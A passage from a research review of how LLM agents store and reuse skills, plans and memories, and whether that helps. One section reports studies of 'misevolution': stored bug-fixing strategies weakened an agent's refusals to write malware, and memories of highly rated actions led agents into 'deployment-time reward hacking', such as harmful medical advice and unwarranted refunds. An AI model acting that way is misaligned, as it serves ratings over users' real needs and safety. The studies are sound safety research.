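Triangle tables therefore offer a more useful lesson than the argument about size. They recorded what each step of a STRIPS plan needed and what the remaining steps would need later, and the executor checked these conditions before every action. Voyager's skills include such checks only if GPT-4 writes them into the code. SkillWeaver checks a function's preconditions when it selects functions for a task, and Shi and colleagues' system checks them before a skill starts, but neither check happens between the steps inside a skill. AgentRR's precondition checks come closest to that, though they remain largely untested.

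Kaelbling (1987) argued in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that following a plan without checking its effects is acceptable for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings, but not for more intelligent agents in open ones. LOOP's weather script, which runs on the user's own computer, is fairly close to the acceptable case. A script that uses an airline's website is not, because the airline can change the site overnight.

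Triangle tables would be hard to copy directly, however. The robot operated in seven rooms with eight doors, and about 160 logical statements described a typical state of its world. Nobody has a similar description of every booking site. An agent would have to check facts such as "an airport is selected" by reading the page, either with code that may go out of date or with a model call. A short yes-or-no question to a small model should still take much less computation than planning the next step.

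The older methods are still useful where a formal description exists. A blog post that reuses the 1972 title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reports that the method in its authors' 2026 conference paper beat the current best planners by replacing names with variables and reasoning backwards from the goal, two ideas from the 1972 work. The post is a self-described advert for the paper, and the results concern formal planning problems, not websites.

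### Choosing between reuse and a new plan

Recent systems differ in when they choose between replaying a stored skill and planning afresh. APC and Basu's classifier choose before the run, from the request alone. AgentRR also compares the present screen with the recorded one, so it can reject a recording if the site has changed. The robot system ViReSkill replays a stored program first and plans again only if the replay fails. This method takes the least computation when failures are obvious and harmless, but it is poorly suited to tasks like buying plane tickets, where the agent may pay for the wrong flight before anything fails.

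Wang and colleagues propose adding simple guards to LOOP, such as checking that a file exists before the step that uses it. They also suggest returning control to a model when a tool's output has an unexpected form. These changes would give LOOP a basic version of the checks that STRIPS had, and the second would probably catch a tool that returns a maintenance notice instead of the weather.

A request-level choice should depend on the cost of a mistake as well as on similarity. Let p be the cost of a new plan and r the cost of reusing an old one. Let e₁ be the chance of an error with reuse, e₀ the chance with a new plan, and H the cost of an error to the user. Reuse is worthwhile when

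(e₁ − e₀) × H < p − r

On FinanceBench, a cache hit saves about 2 cents of planning. If correcting a wrong answer costs a dollar, reuse saves money only if it adds less than about 2 percentage points of error. If correcting it costs ten dollars, the limit is about 0.2 points. With APC's original small planner, the estimated accuracy loss on cache hits was about 12 points, far above both limits.

A system can reduce errors by reusing plans only when it is very confident, but it then loses most of the savings, as in Basu's harder test. Checks during the run could allow a looser confidence threshold, because the agent could abandon a bad match before acting on it.

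Planning again after every step can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. Jonsson and Backstrom describe an agent whose goal is to make p true. When another fact, q, is true, its planner returns a plan to make q false and then p true, and when q is false, it returns a plan to make q true and then p true. Either plan would work if the agent finished it, but the agent takes only the first step before planning again, so it keeps changing q forever and never makes p true.

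A language-model agent's prompt usually includes its earlier steps, which should make an endless loop like this less likely. The agent can still get lost, as the one without stored skills did in ASI's change-of-address task.

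## Do errors in stored experience spread to later tasks?

An agent that learns from its own runs may repeat an error it has stored. If a booking agent picks the wrong airport and stores the run as a success, it may retrieve that run next week, pick the wrong airport again and store a second bad example. The rule for choosing between reuse and a new plan leaves out this repetition, because it includes the harm from an error only once.

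In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (May 2025) measured how closely agents follow their stored runs and what happens when some of those runs are wrong. They tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. Each agent stores past tasks with its outputs, and the software puts the ones most similar to the current task in the prompt as worked examples.

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It sees four past examples.
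- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It sees one.
- CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and names the type of attack. It sees three.

### Similar tasks get similar outputs

For each new task, Xiong and colleagues compared the input with the stored input, and the output with the stored output. With EHRAgent, they measured how close the two questions were by their embeddings, and ran a plagiarism detector on the two programs. For AgentDriver's paths, v₁ and v₂, they used

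exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²)

which is 1 for identical paths and falls towards 0 as they diverge. As the memories filled up, the agents found closer matches for each task, and their outputs came to resemble the stored ones more closely. Xiong and colleagues call this *experience-following*. They saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task.

This correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Similar questions about health records usually need similar code, so the programs would resemble each other even if the agent ignored its examples. The paper's appendix also describes the driving measure as a comparison with the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying, though this may just be a wording error.

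In a second, more convincing experiment, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the paths in AgentDriver's starting memory. The agent's success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks. It stored nothing new during this test, so the bad examples must have caused the drop.

### Errors that build up, and examples that don't help

Xiong and colleagues describe two ways in which following stored experience goes wrong. In one, *error propagation*, the agent copies a mistake from a stored run and then stores the result, so later tasks can copy the mistake too. To measure this, they let AgentDriver retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples. When it stored every run, or every run that a language model approved, the gap widened over more tasks.

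*Misaligned experience replay* occurs when a stored run looks relevant but makes a poor example. The new task resembles the old one, but the agent's output ends up quite different from the stored output. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight might retrieve a run that booked one. The agent then has to rely on its own reasoning, with a misleading example in its prompt.

The table shows how often each agent succeeded under different rules for adding runs to memory.

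| What the agent stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made two of the agents perform worse than if they had learned nothing. Storing only what a model approved helped EHRAgent a great deal, but AgentDriver still performed worse than it did with its starting memory. Systems such as Voyager and AWM may face the same problem because their admission checks rely on a model's verdict. The strictest rule worked best for all three agents, but it needs an answer key. Xiong and colleagues used it in place of a careful human reviewer, and few operators could afford to have such a reviewer check every run.

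### Rules for deleting stored runs

Xiong and colleagues then tested rules for removing runs. One rule, periodic deletion, removes runs that the agent has rarely used recently. For EHRAgent, the software checked every 200 tasks and deleted any run that the agent hadn't retrieved during those 200 tasks.

History-based deletion removes a run if the agent has retrieved it into its prompt more than n times and the average score on those tasks is no higher than a threshold β. With the answer key, EHRAgent used n = 5 and β = 0.7. A run used as an example for six tasks would be deleted if the agent succeeded on four of them (0.67) and kept if it succeeded on five (0.83).

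They also combined the two rules in a formula that multiplies the two tests, which would delete a run only if it met both conditions. But the combined rule left smaller memories than either rule alone, so the software almost certainly deleted runs that met either condition.

With the answer key, the combined rule raised success to 42.9% for EHRAgent, 49.8% for AgentDriver and 63.5% for CIC-IoT Agent. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 10 points over storing everything, but the average calculated from the paper's tables is about 17 points (30 for EHRAgent, 17 for AgentDriver and 3.5 for CIC-IoT Agent). Nearly all of that gain came from being selective about what to add. The combined deletion rule contributed only about 1 point on average and mainly shrank the memories, by about three-quarters or more. History-based deletion alone improved accuracy more, adding about 4 points for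 EHRAgent and CIC-IoT Agent and 1 for AgentDriver.

Deletion can hurt performance when the judge is unreliable. When a language model scored the runs, history-based deletion lowered CIC-IoT Agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%, well below what it achieved by storing everything. The model had too little knowledge of network attacks to tell good examples from bad ones, so some good ones were deleted.

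### A deleted rule can come back

The agents in that study stored whole runs. Many systems also store rules that a model has drawn from runs, and a bad rule can return after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. (The first author is Ruhan Wang, not one of the Wangs who led the work on Voyager and AWM.)

Suppose a booking agent learns the rule "take the first airport in the list" from a few trips where it happened to be right. It follows the rule on twenty more bookings, and most of the travellers don't mind. An operator then notices the problem and deletes the rule, but the twenty runs are still in memory, and in every one the agent clicks the first airport. When a model next summarises those runs, it could easily write the same rule again.

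Wang and colleagues express the chance of this happening in one round of summarising as

q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the model summarises at least one run made with a faulty rule in the prompt, α is the chance that it then writes a faulty rule, and η is the chance that that faulty rule enters the library. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. It doesn't imply that errors grow in number from round to round, or that they return at all. An operator could make q zero by keeping the affected runs from the model that writes the summaries, or make η zero by rejecting every faulty rule.

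The evidence that agents reproduce errors in this way is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if the agent did at least 5 percentage points worse on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points.

However, a flagged rule isn't necessarily wrong. If the agent retrieves a rule and its descendant mainly for hard tasks, both will look harmful even if they are sound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they lack the group sizes needed to judge the gaps statistically. They didn't establish that any new rule contained the same mistake as its parent. It is plausible that rules pass on their mistakes, but nobody has yet shown how often this happens.

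One experiment directly tested whether a faulty rule harms the agent that reads it. GPT-5.5 wrote matched pairs of skills, one with a correct procedure and one with an incorrect one, for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills (about five more tasks) and 20% with the incorrect skills (about one fewer).

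### Guidance that the agent throws away

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps the records of past runs but stores no rules. Before each task, the software retrieves similar runs and uses them in one of four ways. It can put them straight into the prompt, or it can have a model turn them into guidance for this particular task:

- a pattern of actions to imitate, drawn from successful runs
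- a broader strategy, such as the order in which to tackle the parts of the task
- a list of mistakes to avoid, drawn mainly from failed runs.

In a constructed example, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. In one stored run, the agent failed because it tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. The guidance for the new task is to pick up the egg before using the microwave. After the task, the software stores the run and deletes the guidance.

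The software learns which of the four options to use from up to ten similar past tasks. It usually chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks the agent found, and n is the number of those that used the option. A success earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 if a model had to write guidance. The second term makes the agent more likely to retry options it has rarely tried.

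Wang and colleagues tested the design on household chores described in text (ALFWorld), shopping on a simulated site (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted a separate set. The table gives average success rates over three repetitions.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Stored runs | Stored rules | Stored runs and rules |
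|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 30.6% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 52.6% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 97.3% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
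| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 53.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 54.1% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% |

Discarding the guidance did best in seven of the nine settings. Both exceptions involve Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the three models on average. On ScienceWorld, storing both runs and rules did best. On ALFWorld, the top score was 98.0%, from an older method called Reflexion, in which the agent writes notes on its own failures. Both differences amount to about one task, so they could easily be chance. Still, Anti-Persistence helped Gemma much less than it helped Llama. With Llama on WebShop, discarding the guidance beat storing runs by 1 point, which is also too small to mean much.

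Stored rules did worse than stored runs in seven of the nine settings, so turning experience into rules usually lost something useful. This is a slightly stronger finding than AWM's on WebArena, where workflows extracted by a model did no better than lightly edited runs.

The most direct test of discarding guidance compared two versions of the same method, one that discarded guidance and one that kept it for later tasks. With Llama on ALFWorld, keeping it cut success from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below an agent with no memory (29.3%). Success fell by 12.3 points for Llama on WebShop, 6.7 for Qwen on WebShop and 3.3 for Qwen on ALFWorld. Error reproduction could explain these losses, but a simpler possibility is that advice written for one task, such as heating an egg, may be bad advice for another, such as cleaning a mug.

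Checking rules before storing them only partly helped. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules on WebShop, the score of an agent with stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. These scores are single totals without any measure of uncertainty, so the sizes of the changes may not be reliable.

In Anti-Persistence, the agent often works out its guidance afresh, which is the opposite of what a plan cache aims for. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that their design needed the fewest model calls on average, but only by a small margin. Their figures work out at about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for stored runs. The design needed the fewest calls of the four in only one of the nine settings. The comparison also ignores the length of each call.

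Errors can still spread under this design because bad guidance can lead to a bad run, which the agent stores and may learn from later. The agent also has to keep rediscovering reliable rules.

### Agents can become less safe without an attacker

The errors described so far made agents fail at their tasks. An agent can also become more harmful while succeeding by the measure it learns from. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for unintended and harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself.

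Shao and colleagues first tested memory with SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts. They ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of fixing bugs from a standard benchmark, then asked it to write harmful software. Adding the stored strategies to its prompt lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the rate at which it produced working harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%.

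The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, so nobody had taught the agent to help attackers. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the strategies caused the change. A long block of coding advice, whatever its content, might make a model less likely to refuse.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models a memory of past actions and the ratings they had earned. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which the highest-rated kind of action was wrong for the new request. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring replies had earned good ratings advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models chose a harmful action in 71.8% of cases on average with the memory, and in none without it. Shao and colleagues call this "deployment-time reward hacking" because the agent repeats what earned high ratings instead of doing what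 the user needs.

The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the 71.8% measures how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often an agent would build one up in ordinary work. To study that, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Some time after round 50, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. This is one simulation with ten test questions, but it shows how a single stored success can change an agent's behaviour.

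Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a similar test with 40 cases and 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026). The table shows the share of unsafe responses, averaged over those models.

| Area | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

Newer models can still have this problem. With memory, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 0% to 50% in medicine, though it stayed at 0% in finance. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any area, with or without memory, so a misleading memory doesn't have to lead to bad decisions. Memory also explains only part of the sales figure, because the other ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of those cases without it. Both studies come from Shanghai AI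 Laboratory and share several authors, so an independent test would be valuable.

A warning in the prompt helps somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, the average rate of harmful actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Liu and colleagues call this kind of protection superficial.

### Reusing a tool where it isn't safe

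Shao and colleagues also tested tools that agents write for themselves. In each of 25 cases, the agent first did a harmless task and could save a tool for it, such as a program that unpacks an archive. It then received a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive containing a file whose path leads outside the chosen folder, so that unpacking it carelessly would overwrite a system file.

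A language model judged an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafe across the eight models tested, with rates from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The figure in the paper's introduction is "over 76%", but the results table doesn't support that. In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool itself had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, usually by leaving out a check.

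These results show that agents often write and use tools unsafely, but not that storing the tools made matters worse. Showing that would require a comparison with agents that write a new tool for the second task, and those agents might well make the same mistakes.

In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list of details such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The list was adequate for customer records, but nothing in the tool limited its use to them. A precondition on the type of record could have stopped the agent or made it reconsider the list.

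### Do tool libraries only ever grow?

In their June survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that once a dangerous tool has proved useful, it remains in the library through every later generation of the agent, so these risks can only build up. They call this an "irreversible capability ratchet".

As a description of all skill libraries, this is wrong. It fits Voyager, which never removes a program. But Shi and colleagues' system repairs and merges skills, and Alzubi and colleagues' system replaces weaker versions with better ones. AutoRefine, which Wang and colleagues adapted for their comparison, deletes skills outright. Every second round, it removes the lowest-scoring 20% of the skills that the agent has used at least three times. The score is roughly

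(successes / uses) × log(1 + uses)

A narrower version of the claim still holds, because all these systems judge a skill by how well it performs. An agent might succeed in 18 of the 20 tasks where it uses a tool that unpacks archives without checking their paths. That tool would score about twice as high as a careful one with three successes in three uses, so AutoRefine would delete the careful one first. Similarly, in the customer-service simulation, a rule that deleted memories with poor ratings would have kept the memory of the refund.

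Lin and colleagues similarly argue that when software selects memories by task performance, it gradually loses those about safety, such as a reminder to run users' code only in a sandbox. That seems likely, but the experiments they cite by Shao and colleagues don't demonstrate it. The agent tested, SE-Agent, started with no stored memories, so it had no safety reminders to lose, and its early refusals came from the model's training.

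They also describe a forgotten memory as permanently lost unless a person restores it. But if the agent keeps its old runs, a model can draw the same lesson from them again, whether sound or faulty. An operator who deletes a dangerous skill therefore also has to find the skills that a model later derived from it, and keep the runs that used it from serving as examples. That requires a log of which skills were in the prompt during each run.

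## Do the gains come from reusing what was stored?

An agent with a skill library can outperform one without a library even if it never reuses anything it stored. To build the library, the model writes candidate skills, tests them, corrects the ones that fail, and often attempts the same task several times. Any of this extra work could raise the success rate by itself. For example, a booking agent that explores an airline's site for reusable routines before it books may get the right flight only because it looked at the site twice.

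To tell whether the gains come from reuse, researchers have to check whether stored items turn up in later work. In *direct reuse*, the agent calls a stored function again or copies a stored text unchanged, as when a Voyager program calls `mineCobblestone`. In *indirect reuse*, the agent uses the stored item as an example and writes something new that resembles it. If GPT-4 reads five old programs and writes a sixth without calling them, any reuse is indirect. Comparing success rates with and without a library, as the Voyager paper does, can't separate the two kinds of reuse.

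### Two mathematics systems with single-use libraries

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for reuse in two systems that solve mathematics problems. One of them, TroVE, has a model write 15 Python programs for each question from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Five start from scratch, five add a new helper function to the library, and five use a function already in it. TroVE then runs the programs and picks an answer by majority vote.

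The vote helps even if the library is empty. Suppose five of the 15 programs give the right answer and the other ten each give a different wrong answer. The right answer wins, although two-thirds of the programs are wrong.

TroVE's final libraries held only 15 functions after 3,201 test questions, not counting imports of standard Python packages. Two of the 15 appeared again in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. GPT-style models can write either function in a few lines without a stored copy.

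Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then stopped TroVE from using its library but kept the total at 15 programs per question. Accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tried, and two of the gains were statistically significant. In number theory, for example, it increased from 25.8% to 29.0%. So on most of these subjects, TroVE would have done better with fresh attempts in place of the five programs that drew on the library.

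The other system, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its *prover* attempts the problems and proposes lemmas, small results that help to prove larger ones. Its *evolver* tries to prove those lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. LEGO-Prover built up more than 20,000 lemmas this way.

The prover's published logs cover the final attempt on each problem it solved. It was given 1,233 lemmas in those attempts, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Counting lemmas that kept their name but changed in wording raises the total to six, each reused once.

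The logs don't show whether lemmas helped as examples or whether the evolver reused them without leaving a record. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested this by giving each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass between problems. LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem. The test used just 12 problems and two trials, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from sharing. They suggested that LEGO-Prover's gains came mainly from breaking problems into steps and retrying lemmas that had failed.

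### LEGO-Prover on an equal budget

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover again with newer models. They first confirmed that the prover could use a lemma from its prompt. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained such a lemma verbatim. But no lemma appeared verbatim in the proofs of two different problems with any of the three models they tried.

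To look for indirect reuse, they measured how closely each lemma resembled each proof. Let N be the number of words in the lemma, and d the smallest number of those words that would have to be deleted or replaced for the lemma to appear in the proof, with any amount of other text in between. The score is

d / N

The score is 0 if the whole lemma appears in order, and 1 if none of it does. Lemmas that the prover had seen resembled at least one proof more closely than unseen lemmas did, which is evidence that the prover learned something from them. This difference disappeared when the researchers looked for lemmas that resembled two proofs. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with a second problem.

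They then compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system in which a model turns a written proof directly into a formal one. LEGO-Prover's developers had given both systems the same number of attempts. But LEGO-Prover's evolver also runs in the background, so each of its attempts cost about 6 times as much with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and about 14 times as much with o3-mini. The table shows the share of problems each system solved with equal attempts and with equal spending.

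| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% of problems | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover led when both methods had the same number of attempts, but lost all or nearly all of that lead when costs were equal. With GPT-4o-mini, it did worse in both comparisons. The GPT-4o-mini result is the most reliable because the others use small samples. A tenth of the test set is about 24 problems, so a gap of four percentage points is a single problem. The results are strong evidence that extra computation explains most of LEGO-Prover's apparent advantage, but they don't rule out a small benefit from the library with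 better models.

A library might also need time to become useful, so cutting LEGO-Prover's run short could be unfair. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore let Draft-Sketch-Prove continue until it had cost roughly as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. Draft-Sketch-Prove stayed well ahead with GPT-4o-mini, and the two methods were about level with GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't afford the same test with o3-mini.

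In April 2025 they knew of no other study of a language model's skill library that had controlled for computation. That criticism applies to many results in this field, though they might still hold under a fairer test.

### TroVE with 15 samples against 15

The TroVE paper reported a score of 20% on MATH, compared with 12% for the same model writing programs without a library. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) found that the model scored 14% when it wrote one program per question. This is close to the original 12%, so the original comparison probably allowed the model one program per question and TroVE 15. When the model wrote 15 programs and the answer was chosen by vote, it scored 24%, compared with 22% for TroVE in the same re-evaluation.

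They also found a mistake in TroVE's published code that had lowered its score. The code took a vote within each group of five programs and then another among the three winners. A right answer with two votes in every group could lose in all three groups, even though it would have won a single vote among all 15 programs. Correcting this raised TroVE's score to 25%. The remaining lead of one point was not statistically significant.

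A better way of choosing among the answers would help far more than the library did, because the vote discards many correct answers from both systems. If the selection step always picked the correct answer when one of the 15 programs produced it, TroVE would score 44% and the model without a library would score 43%.

Sesterhenn and colleagues used only CodeLlama-7B, the small model from the original experiment, so a stronger model might write better functions or recognise more chances to use them. Berlot-Attwell worked on all three of these studies, so a test by an independent group would be useful.

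### Web tasks repeat more than maths problems

A library can't help much if the tasks have little in common. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions are too varied for learned functions to be useful, because standard Python packages already cover what the questions have in common. Their studies are therefore good evidence against two systems, but weaker evidence about whether libraries help when tasks repeat.

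WebArena's tasks have much more in common. On a test with one task per template, AWM scored 33.2% against BrowserGym's 20.5%, which suggests that its workflows also carry over to tasks that overlap only in part. But AWM and BrowserGym are different agents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory. The later comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet isolates it better, and AWM's gain there was much smaller.

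TroVE draws its additional samples while answering a question, so they can help with that question whether or not it reuses anything. AWM judges a run and extracts workflows only after the task is over, so this extra work can affect only later tasks, and only through what AWM stored. Extra computation is therefore a less likely explanation for AWM's gains than for TroVE's, though a longer prompt might still change an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the advice in it.

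Not all work outside mathematics is repetitive. DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own Python functions, achieved a leading score on GAIA, the mixed set of assistant tasks, but seldom reused its stored functions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that its developers gave every agent 20 steps even though DynaSaur's steps each use more computation, which may explain its higher score.

### When a stored rule costs more than it saves

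Even a rule that an agent does reuse may not be worth keeping. Steven Minton described this *utility problem* in 1988, and at greater length in 1990, in work on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules to guide its search. A rule saved time when it applied, but PRODIGY also had to spend time checking whether it applied. Minton defined a rule's value as

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking

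If the result is negative, the program runs faster without the rule. A program that keeps every rule it learns can therefore be slower than one that learns nothing. Plan caches involve the same trade-off, and their break-even condition depends on hit rates and lookup overhead.

Soar had a similar difficulty. In 1990 Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed that some of its chunks took so long to match against the current situation that learning slowed the program down, even though it had fewer problems to work out. They proposed restricting how Soar could represent facts, which limited the computation needed for matching but made some knowledge more awkward to express.

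Adapting an old plan can also be hard. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, modifying a plan is no easier than making a new one. It can be harder if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible. After a cancelled flight, a traveller could take any route that works, but one who must keep as many bookings as possible has to compare routes. In practice, adaptation can take very little computation, as APC shows, but this is partly because APC doesn't guarantee that the adapted plan is correct.

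Checking whether an Agent Skill applies takes at least the 100 or so tokens of its name and description, which go into every prompt. If using the skill saves 5,000 tokens, there is a net saving only when more than one request in 50 needs it. A skill someone uses every day easily meets that threshold, but most skills in a library of several hundred are much less likely to. Minton's formula also leaves out selection errors, which matter more for language models than for PRODIGY. PRODIGY could determine exactly whether a rule's conditions held, whereas a model reading a list of descriptions may choose the wrong skill or overlook the right one.

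### Skills written by people

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that agents would do better with libraries written by people. SkillsBench, a benchmark released in 2026, tests this by giving agents the same tasks with and without human-selected ("curated") skills. Its latest version has 87 tasks in areas such as finance, flood analysis and computer security, and a program checks each result. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

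This gain is large and consistent, but the choice of tasks favours skills because SkillsBench required contributors to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills than without. SkillsBench also had no control condition that added irrelevant text of the same length, although the gains are so large that length alone is unlikely to explain them.

The skills can also come close to giving the agent the answer. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must find the days on which certain rivers flooded. One of its three skills explains how to download the water levels, another gives the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and the third contains code for counting flood days. An agent that follows them has little left to work out. The benchmark shows that good instructions help a great deal, but it doesn't show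 that a skill written for one task will help with the next.

Curated skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually by a few points. In the cases that the developers examined, a skill had led the agent to use an elaborate method when a simpler one would have worked, or to use software that it couldn't debug. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, and those with four or more gained about 10. This compares different tasks, so it doesn't prove that the extra skills caused the smaller gain.

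### Finding a skill among 34,198

SkillsBench gives the agent the right skills, but an agent with a large library has to find them and may fail. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and tested three models on 84 of the benchmark's tasks, making the search harder in stages.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, agent told to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
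| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain over having no skills shrank from 20 points to 3. The other two models did slightly worse with skills from the general collection than with none. These drops are small, but they are consistent with the utility problem. A weaker model uses compute to search for and read skills, and may then follow advice that doesn't suit the task.

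Part of the loss occurs before any searching starts. When Claude was given the curated skills and could decide whether to load them, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. Adding unrelated skills, so that it had five to choose from, cut this to 31% and lowered its success rate from 51.2% to 43.5%. Kimi loaded skills much more readily but gained nothing from being told to load them all, so loading a skill is not enough if the agent doesn't apply it properly.

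The search also misses relevant skills. Claude did best when it could search by both meaning and keyword, rewrite its queries and inspect the results. Even then, its top five results contained an average of 65.5% of the curated skills for a task. With keyword search alone, the figure was 26.6%. This keyword search differs from APC's keyword matching, where a model chooses the keywords for both the stored plans and the new requests. Thousands of people with no shared vocabulary wrote the public skills.

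Liu and colleagues recovered much of the loss by having the agent rewrite the skills it found. The agent reads the task and the skills, attempts a solution, judges how it went, and writes new skills that combine the useful parts. When the collection included the curated skills, this raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without the curated skills, rewriting made almost no difference to Claude's score (38.4% to 37.9%), so the method seems to need good skills to start with.

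As with TroVE and LEGO-Prover, some of this method's gain may come from extra computation, because the agent practices the task once before its scored attempt. A fairer comparison would give an agent without skills the same practice and let it keep its notes. Rewriting skills without seeing the task avoids this problem, but it raised Claude's score only from 40.1% to 42.0%.

The best evidence that public skills help with ordinary work comes from a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks weren't designed around skills. Claude scored 57.7% without skills and 61.4% with skills it found in the collection, a gain of about three tasks. Kimi gained a similar amount and Qwen gained nothing. Rewriting the skills for each task raised Claude's score to 65.5%.

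### Skills that models write for themselves

Most of the systems described so far write their own skills. Jiang and colleagues' survey, from February 2026, reports that self-generated skills lowered the success rate on SkillsBench by an average of 1.3 points. That figure belongs to an earlier version of the benchmark. The latest version shows larger losses for the three combinations tested:

| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Curated skills |
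|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

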